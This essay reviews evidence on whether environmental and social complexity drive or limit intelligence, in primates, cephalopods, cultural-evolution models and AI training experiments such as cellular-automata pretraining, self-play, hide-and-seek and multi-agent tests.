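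Grabowski and colleagues also list 17 earlier studies, 11 of which found that some measure of group size mattered. According to their list, six of those 11 tested no ecological explanation, so they could not have shown that diet mattered more.

The results also depend on how researchers measure brain size. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) compared 44 published analyses. Sociality was associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. Researchers don't agree on which measure best reflects intelligence, so their choice can determine whether the evidence favors the social or the dietary hypothesis.

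In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), Dunbar argues that the studies that found no link between brain size and group size tested what limits brain growth rather than what drives it. In Dunbar's account, large groups protect primates from predators, living in large groups requires a large brain, and eating more fruit provides the energy for it. Across pairs of primate species, differences in group size had a correlation of 0.61 with differences in brain size relative to body size. Of six possible causal orders, the data supported only the one in which group size affects brain size, which then affects body size.

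This leaves the social explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. The data set has only 31 pairs of species, one of the clusters Dunbar sorted them into contains only the human-chimpanzee pair, and the causal test still relies on correlations.

Outside the primates, group size is a poor predictor of brain size. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Many of these animals live alone, die after breeding once and sometimes eat one another. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those in open water, and brain size was about two-thirds as strongly associated with habitat as with body size. Species that live in groups had slightly smaller brains, although the data are also compatible with no effect. The seafloor has more food and more species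 than open water, so it offers both more to learn and more energy for learning, which "habitat difficulty" does not quite describe.

Basava and colleagues cite other studies in which solitary mole rats and solitary reptiles had larger brains than social ones. But they also cite a review of many studies, with evidence mostly from mammals and birds, which found that sociality and cognition generally go together, both across and within species. Social life may well have promoted intelligence in some animals, but Evans and colleagues are wrong to treat habitat as ruled out.

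### What comparisons of species can show

Even a strong correlation between brain size and group size would not show which caused the other. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains may grow for some other reason and then allow a species to live in larger groups or more changeable habitats. The possible causes are also hard to separate because diet, range, lifespan, body size and social life tend to change together. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, which covers 95 living and fossil primate species, adds thumb length to this list. Brain expansion on the human scale also happened in only one lineage, so researchers have a single case to explain.

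Animals also create part of the environment they adapt to. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* explains that when animals use their intelligence in uncertain relationships, their new behaviour changes the social environment and may open new evolutionary paths. A statistical model that treats group life as a fixed outside cause leaves out this feedback.

Brain size is a rough proxy for intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) notes that the cow is no cleverer. Much of a large animal's brain deals with its larger body. Neurons also differ in size between species. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, but a rodent brain with that many would weigh about 45 kilograms. An octopus has most of its nerve cells outside its brain.

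### An energy model of human brain growth

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) tries to get beyond correlations by calculating what brain size would evolve under different conditions. In the model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, and those skills bring in energy by helping her overcome four kinds of challenge. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of challenges that best reproduced the adult brain and body size of modern humans.

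| Challenge | Who faces what | Share in the best mixture | Effect on brain size when it replaces ecological challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | One individual against nature | 60% | – |
| Cooperative | Two partners against nature | 30% | Smaller |
| Competition between groups | Two partners against two rivals | 10% | Usually smaller |
| Competition between individuals | One individual against another | About 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on the returns to skill |

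These percentages are shares of the challenges people faced, not measures of how much each kind of challenge contributed to their large brains. Cooperation makes up 30 percent of the mixture but reduces brain size, because an individual with a skilled partner can save energy by learning less. Competition can start an arms race, but food becomes so hard to obtain against large-brained rivals that a large brain no longer brings in enough to justify the energy it uses, and individuals do better by reproducing early. In the model, the human brain therefore grew because of ecological challenges, the kind of cause that Evans and colleagues reject.

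Ecological challenges led to brains of human size only when the returns to learning fell slowly, so that someone who already had many skills still gained from acquiring more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have this effect, because a young person surrounded by knowledgeable adults always has more to learn. Social life would then have mattered as a source of knowledge, even if it wasn't the main source of problems to solve.

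*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the model to follow brain size through time. A challenging ecology and what looks like accumulating culture again produced large brains, but without direct selection for brain size. Brains became larger because the same genetic changes also increased the number of mature egg follicles, which raised fertility. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on the follicles, which rule out direct selection for a larger brain.

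González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the results with fossils. The final brain sizes matched well, but the model's Neanderthals reached theirs too early, and the paths of two early human species swung up and down unrealistically. Skills in the model serve only to obtain energy. The ability to win mates or allies has no benefit unless it brings in food, so the model could underestimate the importance of social life.

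### Complexity that is worth learning

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a more general explanation in 1996. His environmental complexity thesis is that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment. Complexity here means variety in the conditions an agent may face, including social ones. On this view, researchers who argue over fruit and group size disagree about which kind of variety mattered most. The thesis concerns what cognition is for, so it doesn't predict that every complex habitat will produce clever animals.

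Intelligence helps only if variation in the environment affects the animal and the animal can tell which condition it is in. Suppose a bird's food is in the trees in half of all years and on the ground in the other half, and a sign such as early rain indicates the right place 80 percent of the time. A bird that always looks in the trees is right half the time, while one that learns to follow the sign is right 80 percent of the time. If the food is in the trees in 90 percent of years, the same sign is useless, because a bird that always looks in the trees is right 90 percent of the time and one that follows the sign is still right only 80 percent of the time.

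The speed of change matters too. A letter to the review Inference (2021) describes models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that compare three ways of acquiring behaviour. Inherited behaviour is best when the world hardly changes between generations, and copying others is best when it changes somewhat faster. When the world changes very fast, each animal does better to learn by trial and error, because what its parents knew is out of date. A new technology that changes the world quickly could therefore make human experience less valuable even as it gives people more to learn.

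Muthukrishna, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and their colleagues combine several of these ideas in the cultural brain hypothesis. They assume that large brains have biological drawbacks but can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps animals survive and breed. It can be about food and predators or about other members of the group.

Their simulation follows 50 groups, each starting with 10 animals, for 200,000 generations. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 percent chance of dying before it can breed, and at size 100 it is certain to die. Knowledge reduces the risk. Animals can learn by trial and error or from others, and how much they rely on each method evolves. Groups that know more can support more members.

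Muthukrishna and colleagues did not build a direct link between brain size and group size into their simulation, but the two became correlated. The correlation was 0.72 among simulated species that learned mainly from others and 0.42 among those that relied mainly on trial and error. Large groups hold more knowledge, which makes the benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks, and the extra knowledge in turn supports larger groups. Under a narrow range of conditions, including very accurate copying, this feedback led to runaway growth of the kind seen in human ancestors.

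The simulated correlations are similar to those in real primates, but the comparison is not a precise test, because the simulated values depend on which settings the researchers chose to include. The match is also weaker for the length of the learning period, which had a correlation of only 0.17 with brain size among the simulated social learners. In real primates, the correlation between brain size and the juvenile period is 0.61.

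The limit in this model is close to the limit on growth defined here, since a larger brain wastes energy unless the animal can find enough knowledge to fill it. The model also shows that social organisation is not sufficient. When the simulation began with animals that copied one another but had little to copy, evolution at first favoured those that learned for themselves.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

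Human brains have not grown over the past 100,000 years and have probably shrunk slightly, but people now know vastly more. Evans and colleagues therefore have a much better case here for the importance of social organisation. Henrich argued in 2004 that the number of people who learn from one another limits how much know-how they can keep, using Tasmania as his main example.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there with one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Older archaeological sites contain bone tools and fish remains, but both largely disappear from the record between about 4,000 and 3,500 years ago.

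In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or insight. If α measures the usual loss in copying, β measures how widely the results vary, and N is the number of learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

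When α is eight times β, a skill survives only in a population above about 1,670. When α is nine times β, the population must exceed about 4,550. A population of 4,000 could therefore keep the easier skill but would slowly lose the harder one.

Critics dispute both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers make more elaborate tools where their food supply is riskier, so a simple toolkit may only show that people did not need a complicated one. Giving up fish could have been sensible if seals and shellfish provided more energy for less work. Mainlanders also went on inventing after the sea rose, so some of the difference from the mainland may not reflect a loss. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people in small societies often learn crafts from their parents instead of from the best craftsperson. They also pointed to studies in which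 environmental risk predicted hunter-gatherers' toolkits but population size did not. Henrich and colleagues replied that the relevant number is how many people share information, which may differ greatly from the recorded population.

That number is easier to estimate on islands. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands also seemed to increase the variety of tools. This supports Henrich's argument, but ten societies are a small sample, and the benefit of adding people shrinks quickly as populations grow. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool.

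In laboratory experiments, researchers can choose the group size. Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets on computers. Larger groups were less likely to lose what they had learned, improved their designs more often and were better at maintaining both skills. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues had ten successive "generations" of participants learn an image-editing task, and found that skill accumulated when newcomers could learn from five people but not when they could learn from only one. However, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no advantage in larger groups when people made paper aeroplanes, perhaps because the task was too simple for extra people to contribute much.

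Groups sometimes solve problems better when their members have less contact. In a later experiment, Derex and Boyd found that groups whose members only sometimes exchanged information reached more complex solutions than groups whose members could always see each other's work. The fully connected groups tended to settle on the same approach early, so they had fewer different ideas to combine.

### Whether brains stopped growing for physical reasons

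A rival explanation is that human brains stopped getting larger because larger ones would have needed too much energy to develop and run. That would make the limit technological. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its resting energy, and in newborns it uses about 65 percent. Anthropologists have also suggested that a larger head would not fit through the birth canal of an animal that walks upright, although human brains do most of their growing after birth.

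According to Scientific American, signals also take longer to cross a larger brain unless the axons, the fibres that carry them, become thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 percent faster. In most mammals, neurons also become larger and more widely spaced as the brain grows. Primates largely avoid this, which may be one reason they are so intelligent for the size of their brains.

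Noise limits how small the brain's parts can be. Neurons send signals by opening channels in their membranes, and heat sometimes opens a channel at random. An axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres has so few channels that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

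The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who helped calculate these figures, doubts that they imply a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead. Fossils support this view. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report brain volumes of 1,600 to 1,700 cubic centimetres for some later Neanderthals, well above the average for people today. Larger brains than ours could therefore evolve, at least for a while, but their benefits may not have outweighed their drawbacks.

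This makes it difficult to separate the physical explanation from the environmental one. Suppose a brain of size b raises an animal's fitness by k ln b, where k depends on how useful learning is in its environment, and lowers it by cb, where c is the fitness lost per unit of brain. The best size is then k/c. Doubling k has the same effect on brain size as halving c, so we can't tell from brain size alone which has happened. Brains may have stopped growing because the drawbacks of more tissue were too large, because its benefits were too small, or both.

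Social organisation may even have become important because of the physical limits on individuals. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that once brains could hardly grow any larger, people increased their knowledge in other ways, such as dividing it among specialists and spending longer in education. Culture and computers may have reduced the pressure for greater individual intelligence, according to Scientific American.

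### Why the inference to machines is weak

If people relied on society because their brains could not grow larger, human history is poor evidence that machines must also rely on it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. An AI developer can use many megawatts and has no such limit on the size of the hardware. Animals also have to find enough food to make up for the energy their brains use, while a developer can pay for an ability long before anyone finds a use for it.

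Henrich's model also gives different results for software. Exact copying makes α zero, so a population of any size can preserve its knowledge. But if the copies also behave identically, β is zero too, and no system improves on what it copied. If the systems try different things and still copy the best result without loss, raising their number from a thousand to a million only about doubles the gain in each generation. This somewhat supports the view that a varied society of AI systems would learn more than identical copies, but the model is a simple one of human apprentices, and AI systems can combine discoveries in ways that apprentices can't.

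Octopuses show that considerable intelligence can evolve without much social life, but this doesn't mean that an AI system could become highly capable in an environment with little to learn from. An octopus learns alone in one of the richest habitats in the sea, with a nervous system that evolved there over hundreds of millions of years. Even a language model that has never interacted with another agent has learned from the writing of millions of people.

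## Experiments that vary how rich an agent's environment is

In nature, brains, diets and social groups changed together, so it is hard to tell which changes caused the others. Researchers can avoid this problem in computer experiments by training copies of one learner in richer and poorer environments, then giving every copy the same new task. If an environment's complexity limits intelligence, the copies in poorer environments should stop improving once they have learned what their environments can teach.

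### Training on simple worlds of different complexity

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. Their environments were elementary cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight colour combinations three cells can have, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules turn the whole row one colour, and some produce repeating stripes. Others produce apparent chaos, or structures that move and collide in intricate ways.

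The team trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each on the output of a single rule. Each copy was given 60 rows of 100 cells and learned to predict what came next. The team then froze each copy's inner layers and retrained only its input and output layers on new tasks, so that differences between copies would reflect what each had learned from its automaton.

| New task | What the team measured | Correlation with the automaton's complexity |
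|---|---|---|
| Continue a sequence of shapes that change colour | Speed of learning | 0.73 |
| Continue a sequence of shapes that change colour, turn and move | Speed of learning | 0.39 |
| Predict the next move in strong players' chess games | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
| Find the best move in Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps | Speed of learning | 0.63 |

Complexity here depends on how many distinct chunks the data contain, so repetitive data score low. More complex automata produced better learners on every task, although complexity explained only about 15 percent of the variation on the harder shape task. The order of the rows also mattered. When the team shuffled them in time, which kept each row's pattern but destroyed the connection between rows, the copies learned the easier shape task much more slowly.

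Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn the most from automata of intermediate complexity, because performance rises with complexity but falls again when an automaton is too chaotic. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise. It comes mainly from models trained on a few chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, which did poorly on the harder shape task and on chess. As a group, models trained on chaotic rules still did better on the shape tasks than those trained on uniform or repetitive ones.

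Their explanation, that chaotic automata are too random to learn from, also has a problem. The next row of any automaton follows exactly from the current one. Under rule 150, for example, a cell turns black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. A network that predicts one row ahead therefore faces no randomness under any rule. Networks trained this way did better on the new tasks than those that predicted five rows ahead. Chaotic rules may still produce poor training data, but the experiment does not show why.

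Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, brought the idea much closer to working language models. They used small grids of cells with ten possible states and generated a new random rule for every training sequence, so a network had to work out each rule from the grids it had already seen instead of memorizing one. They then trained the networks on ordinary web text, mathematics or code.

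The first stage lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, by about 4 to 6 percent in models with 1.6 billion or 3 billion parameters. This stage made up less than 0.2 percent of the largest model's training data, and it helped more than a first stage of ordinary text ten times as long. The effect on reasoning was smaller. For instance, on a school mathematics test with 32 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

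The best level of complexity depended on the later task. Models later trained on code learned most from automata whose output a standard compression program could shrink to 30–40 percent of its original size. Models later trained on web text learned most from the least compressible automata in the comparison, whose output shrank to no less than 50 percent. The code shrank to 32 percent and the web text to 60–70 percent. This suggests that an environment is most useful for training when its complexity is similar to that of the later task.

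Together, the two studies are good evidence that richer surroundings can improve a learner whose machinery stays the same, even if the surroundings contain no language, people or other agents. They don't show that poor surroundings limit what a learner can eventually do. Most copies of GPT-2 eventually solved the shape tasks whichever automaton they had learned from, and the richer automata mainly helped them do so sooner.

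### Opponents as a source of new problems

In 2019 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind argued that agents that learn together can keep creating new problems for one another as they adapt. They called the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. A lone agent in a fixed world eventually solves its problem, and an engineer then has to invent another. When two agents compete, each improvement by one gives the other a new problem to solve.

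OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Bowen Baker and colleagues published the same year, is the best-known example. Two teams of simulated agents played in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had some time to prepare, then scored when no seeker could see them, while the seekers scored when at least one could. The agents received no reward for using objects.

| Stage | Who adapted | New behaviour |
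|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both teams | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | Hiders | They build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| 3 | Seekers | They use ramps to climb over the walls |
| 4 | Hiders | They lock the ramps or take them inside beforehand |
| 5 | Seekers | They climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| 6 | Hiders | They lock every box and ramp before the seekers can move |

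The agents needed about 130 million games to reach the fourth stage. Progress stopped after the sixth, when the hiders had locked in place everything the seekers could use. The seekers still had an incentive to find a counter-strategy, but the environment no longer contained one they could discover. When Baker and colleagues trained agents on less varied starting layouts, fewer of the stages appeared.

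The skills agents learned in hide-and-seek carried over only slightly to five new tasks, such as counting objects and building to a plan. The trained agents did slightly better than agents without hide-and-seek training on three of the tasks and showed no clear gain on the other two.

In 2021 a DeepMind team tried to prevent this kind of standstill by generating the world as well as the opponents. In its three-dimensional playground, XLand, one program created new terrain, goals and combinations of players. A second program selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage of its training. The last of five generations of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. These agents scored on almost all newly generated test tasks and could play some games they had never seen, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. XLand extended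 the range over which agents kept improving, but every game still used the same physics and a small set of objects.

Competition does not always lead to progress. In rock-paper-scissors, when one player switches to paper to beat rock, the other switches to scissors, and soon both return to their earlier moves. Both players keep changing strategy, but neither gets better at beating a new opponent.

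### Go and chess: great skill from a few rules

The strongest case against the idea that an environment's complexity limits the growth of intelligence is self-play in board games. AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, and it overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. This should have been impossible if intelligence developed only as far as a complex environment required.

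The rules of Go are short, but the game has an enormous amount of learnable structure. It has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and many subtle patterns separate the good ones from the bad. Noughts and crosses has rules of about the same length but almost no learnable structure. Two copies of a learner that play it against each other soon draw every game and then have nothing left to learn.

This comparison also shows that an opponent can present a game's depth in an order that a learner can follow, although it cannot add depth that the game lacks. If every game ends in a win or a loss, a beginner with a 1 percent chance of beating a grandmaster gets only about 0.08 bits of information from each result, because the result is nearly certain in advance. The beginner would get a full bit from each result against an equal. A learner that plays a copy of itself always has an equal opponent, so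 the difficulty stays right for as long as there is more of the game to learn.

Self-play is therefore a counterexample to the claim that great skill requires a complicated world or a society of other minds. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a learner stops improving once it has learned all the structure within its reach. But that claim may matter little in practice if people can easily write down worlds as deep as Go. Mathematics may be another such world, since a few axioms and a proof checker give an AI system an almost unlimited supply of problems.

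Such skill does not necessarily transfer. DeepMind used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it had to train a new network for each, and the chess network could not play Go at all. Superhuman play in one game adds very little to Legg and Hutter's score, because the score averages over all environments.

The skill can be narrow even within one game. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. The adversary eventually won more than 97 percent of its games by luring KataGo into a type of position it misjudged, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. KataGo's own copies had never exploited this weakness, so it had not learned to defend against it. A population of different opponents might have found the flaw sooner, which suggests that variety among agents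 matters even in a game as deep as Go.

Social skills may transfer better between similar situations. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a language model that learned by playing every part in simulated conversations. The model improved more on some skills that training did not directly reward, especially seeking compromise, than on the scores that training did reward. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models in six negotiation and coordination environments and found that learning in one kind of interaction could help in others. Both results concern transfer between social tasks, which are much more alike than hide-and-seek and counting are.

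### Models that argue with themselves

A language model can also produce several points of view while it works on a problem alone. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Evans and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, rely on the study for their claim that robust reasoning is a social process. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" these models' greater accuracy.

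The first part of the study is observational. Kim and colleagues had another AI model search the reasoning on 8,262 problems for questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations. After controlling for the problem and the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 34 percentage points more likely to contain a question and answer than the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size without the extra training in reasoning. These behaviours were also more common on hard problems, which could be because they help or because difficulty simply produces more hesitation.

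To test for causation, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity that tends to accompany expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and all four conversational behaviours became more frequent.

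This shows that the intervention improved accuracy, but not that conversation did. The LessWrong essay *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that some hidden process could produce both the dialogue and the better reasoning. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results much more often, and checking doesn't require conversation. When Kim and colleagues suppressed the pattern, the conversational behaviours declined, but accuracy fell only from 27.1 to 23.8 percent. If the model's ordinary success depended heavily on internal debate, suppressing the debate should have lowered accuracy more.

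Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, improved the same small model by strengthening patterns that they interpreted as uncertainty, exploration and reflection, with no reference to conversation. The most effective pattern raised the model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, a gain of only four problems. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that strengthening three supposed reasoning patterns in another model, Gemma-3-12B, left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. It argues that a gain from strengthening a pattern is not reliable evidence that the pattern represents reasoning, because adding certain words can also raise scores.

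The training experiments are better evidence. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 steps, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and questions and disagreements became more common in its reasoning without being rewarded. The team then showed example solutions written as dialogue to some copies of the model, showed solutions to the same problems written as monologue to other copies, and trained both groups in the same way.

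| Model and stage of training | Accuracy after dialogue examples | Accuracy after monologue examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The essay on LessWrong notes that the two Qwen versions ended with almost the same accuracy, so dialogue mainly gave that model a faster start. The gap remained in Llama. The dialogues may also have contained more false starts and corrections than the monologues. A fairer comparison would use monologues with as many doubts, checks and reversals as the dialogues.

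The claim by Evans and colleagues is therefore too strong. According to the essay, Kim and colleagues' own statistical analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the reasoning models' advantage to social behaviour, and that analysis can't prove causation. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a format with questions and objections can help small language models learn to reason. These models had already been trained on a vast amount of human conversation, so dialogue may be convenient for them without being essential to reasoning, given that AlphaZero learned without any conversation.

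Even if internal debate helps, that would not show that a model needs a richer social environment. The voices come from one network and bring no new observations, so a model that can produce its own critics has less need of outside ones. Outside critics would be valuable if they knew different things or made different mistakes, but groups of similar models may not differ enough in either way. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave groups of models a version of a familiar card puzzle whose answer they could not have memorized. In reasoning mode, the models still reached high agreement, but mostly on wrong answers.

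### More environments for language-model agents

AI developers face this question in practice when they train agents to use software, search the web and write code. They can make the model larger or give it more kinds of environment to practise in. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues for more environments and distinguishes three kinds of scaling that developers often confuse. For an agent learning to file expense claims, trajectory scaling means recording more of its attempts, task scaling means giving it new kinds of claim in the same program, and environment scaling means giving it other programs with different buttons, errors and rules.

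*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* counts two environments as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them, so rewriting a program's hidden code does not by itself create a new environment. By this standard, XLand mostly varied the tasks, because the physics never changed, while Lee and colleagues varied the environment by giving each sequence its own rule. The distinction is useful because an agent can master thousands of tasks under one set of rules and still fail when the rules change. However, the work is a position paper, and its title is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

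Apodex 1.1 is a working system built on this idea. Its developer, Apodex (2026), trained it in many simulated workplaces with files, searches and code, each with an automatic check on whether the agent had finished the job. The company reports that the model performs about as well as leading systems in finance, science and professional work, despite being much smaller than many of them, and that a version with 35 billion parameters also matches some of them.

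This is evidence that a smaller model can compete after such training, but the comparison doesn't show how much the variety of environments contributed. Apodex also trained the system to divide work among several agents and gave it special software for keeping track of long tasks. Competing systems also differ in their data, designs and training methods.

A direct test would vary both model size and the number of training environments. Developers would train models of each size in, say, 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, with the same total amount of practice, and test them all in environments that none had seen. If a small model trained in 1,000 environments beat a much larger one trained in 10, variety would matter more than size over that range. Lee and colleagues come closest to this test. They trained models of four sizes with and without the automata, and the gain on one collection of web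 text grew from 4 to 6 percent as the model grew from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, so the larger model still benefited from the richer training. But they did not vary the number of rules against model size, and their largest model is small by current standards.

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) seems to recommend the opposite, arguing that AI agents need more predictable environments because errors accumulate over long tasks. If each of six steps in a purchase has a 90 percent chance of success, the whole purchase succeeds only 53 percent of the time. The paper's formula assumes that an agent never retries a step. If the agent notices each failure and can retry once, with an independent 90 percent chance of success, the figure rises to 94 percent. This too is a position paper, and Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs the kind of marketplaces they want to make more predictable.

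The two recommendations are compatible. An agent that practises in a thousand programs, each consistent but with different rules, encounters a lot of structure and very little noise, while one that practises on a single website that shuffles its results at random encounters mostly noise. The cellular automata experiments support varying the rules rather than adding randomness, since shuffling the rows removed much of what made the automata worth learning from.

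### Rich worlds that agents fail to understand

More structure is useful only to an agent that can find it. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with an artificial world of five connected domains, including a production area, a signalling network and a warehouse. An agent reads instruments and experiments on the objects it sees. It first learns a theory that every object works independently at its own rate. The theory fits the first examples exactly, but then each domain shows something the theory can't explain, and at the end of every cycle most of the world goes quiet.

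The true explanation is that several objects can belong to one hidden individual, which acts only once per time step and takes turns among its objects. Just before the end of each cycle, scheduled maintenance assigns all 36 objects to nine individuals, so no more than nine objects can be active at once. Within any single domain, a local explanation such as a shared power supply is plausible, so an agent has to combine evidence from several domains to identify the common cause.

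Li and colleagues varied two kinds of help while keeping the laws of the world the same. Some agents received a general description of the hidden law, without its details. Some received records that placed evidence from different instruments side by side. The team tested eleven models in the same simple setup and two more systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in their developers' own software.

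| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejected the false assumption without a description of the law | 46.1% of episodes, averaged over the eleven models |
| Proposed the hidden individuals without a description of the law | None of the eleven models |
| Effect of the description | Three times as many experiments, but only about one more of the 18 possible findings |
| Effect of the side-by-side records | Smaller still |
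| Exact prediction of a new experiment within 200 actions | None of the 13 systems |
| Exact prediction within 600 actions | One system, with both kinds of help |

The final prediction is a strict test, because an agent must get three numbers exactly right and gets no credit for two. The world itself didn't prevent agents from passing, since a script that follows the right steps can collect all the evidence it needs and commit to a prediction in 39 actions, and the agents were allowed five times as many. They often noticed that the old theory was wrong, but they lacked a better one.

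These agents were limited by their ability to use the evidence, so more domains or clues would probably not have helped them. The experiment tested trained models that could take notes but could not change their networks, so we can infer little from it about how capable they might become after practising in thousands of such worlds. That practice might follow the XLand team's method, in which a program keeps choosing worlds just beyond what the agent can already explain.

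## Experiments that add AI systems to a shared environment

The training experiments changed the world an agent learned in and then tested the agent. Researchers who want to know how AI systems affect everyone else's environment have to keep the world the same and change who is in it. How hard the environment is to learn or predict can then change independently of how well its members do. For example, a market in which every seller always charges the same high price is easy to predict but bad for customers.

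### More agents in an intelligence test

An early experiment of this kind came from research on how to measure intelligence. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) used a test in the tradition of Legg and Hutter's score. An agent moves between nine connected cells, where two scripted characters, Good and Evil, leave positive and negative rewards. Scores run from −1 to 1, and an agent that moves at random averages 0. They tested three simple learning programs, Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, which keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation.

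A simple program that follows Good whenever Good is next to it scored slightly above 0.5. Alone in the test, the learners needed about 10,000 steps to come close to that score. When they shared the nine cells with that program, a random agent and an "oracle" that could foresee Good's next move, they did no better than the random agent. They still scored below 0.02 when only the random agent remained with them, so strong rivals were not the main reason for their low scores. Without the random agent, and with ten times as many steps, two learners reached about 0.2 and the third about 0.1.

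Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the tables. Good, Evil and one learner can be arranged in the nine cells in 648 ways, since Good and Evil never share a cell. Each extra agent multiplies this by nine, so three more agents bring it to 472,392. A learner that treats every arrangement as a separate case can't see most of them in 10,000 steps. The table grows by the same amount whether or not the extra agents are clever.

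Scores dropped partly because agents in the same cell split the reward. The scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to about what one learner earned alone, so sharing may explain most of the three agents' loss in the long run. Sharing can't explain scores below 0.02, but the runs where scores recovered were longer as well as lacking the random agent, so it's impossible to say how much of the recovery came from removing it.

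The team also estimated each environment's algorithmic complexity by using gzip, a file-compression program, to compress a description of the cells and of Good and Evil's movements. The learners still did better in simpler environments, but this measure leaves out the other agents, which had made the same nine cells much harder. The size of that effect reflects the learning algorithms of the time. A modern neural network can treat similar arrangements alike and could learn to ignore an agent that moves at random.

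### Seven agents and a limited resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied AI agents competing for a scarce resource, such as charging points or space on a wireless channel. In each round, seven agents independently decide whether to try to use a resource with room for C of them. If more than C try, the resource overloads. An agent gains a point if it tries when there is room or holds back when there is an overload. Otherwise, it loses a point.

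The agents use six small, old language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Each model receives a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and gives a probability for each possible next number. A separate program adds up the probabilities for numbers no greater than C to get f, the forecast chance that there will be room. The agent then tries with probability

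$$p f + (1-p)(1-f)$$

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If f is 10 percent, the follower tries 10 percent of the time and its opposite 90 percent of the time.
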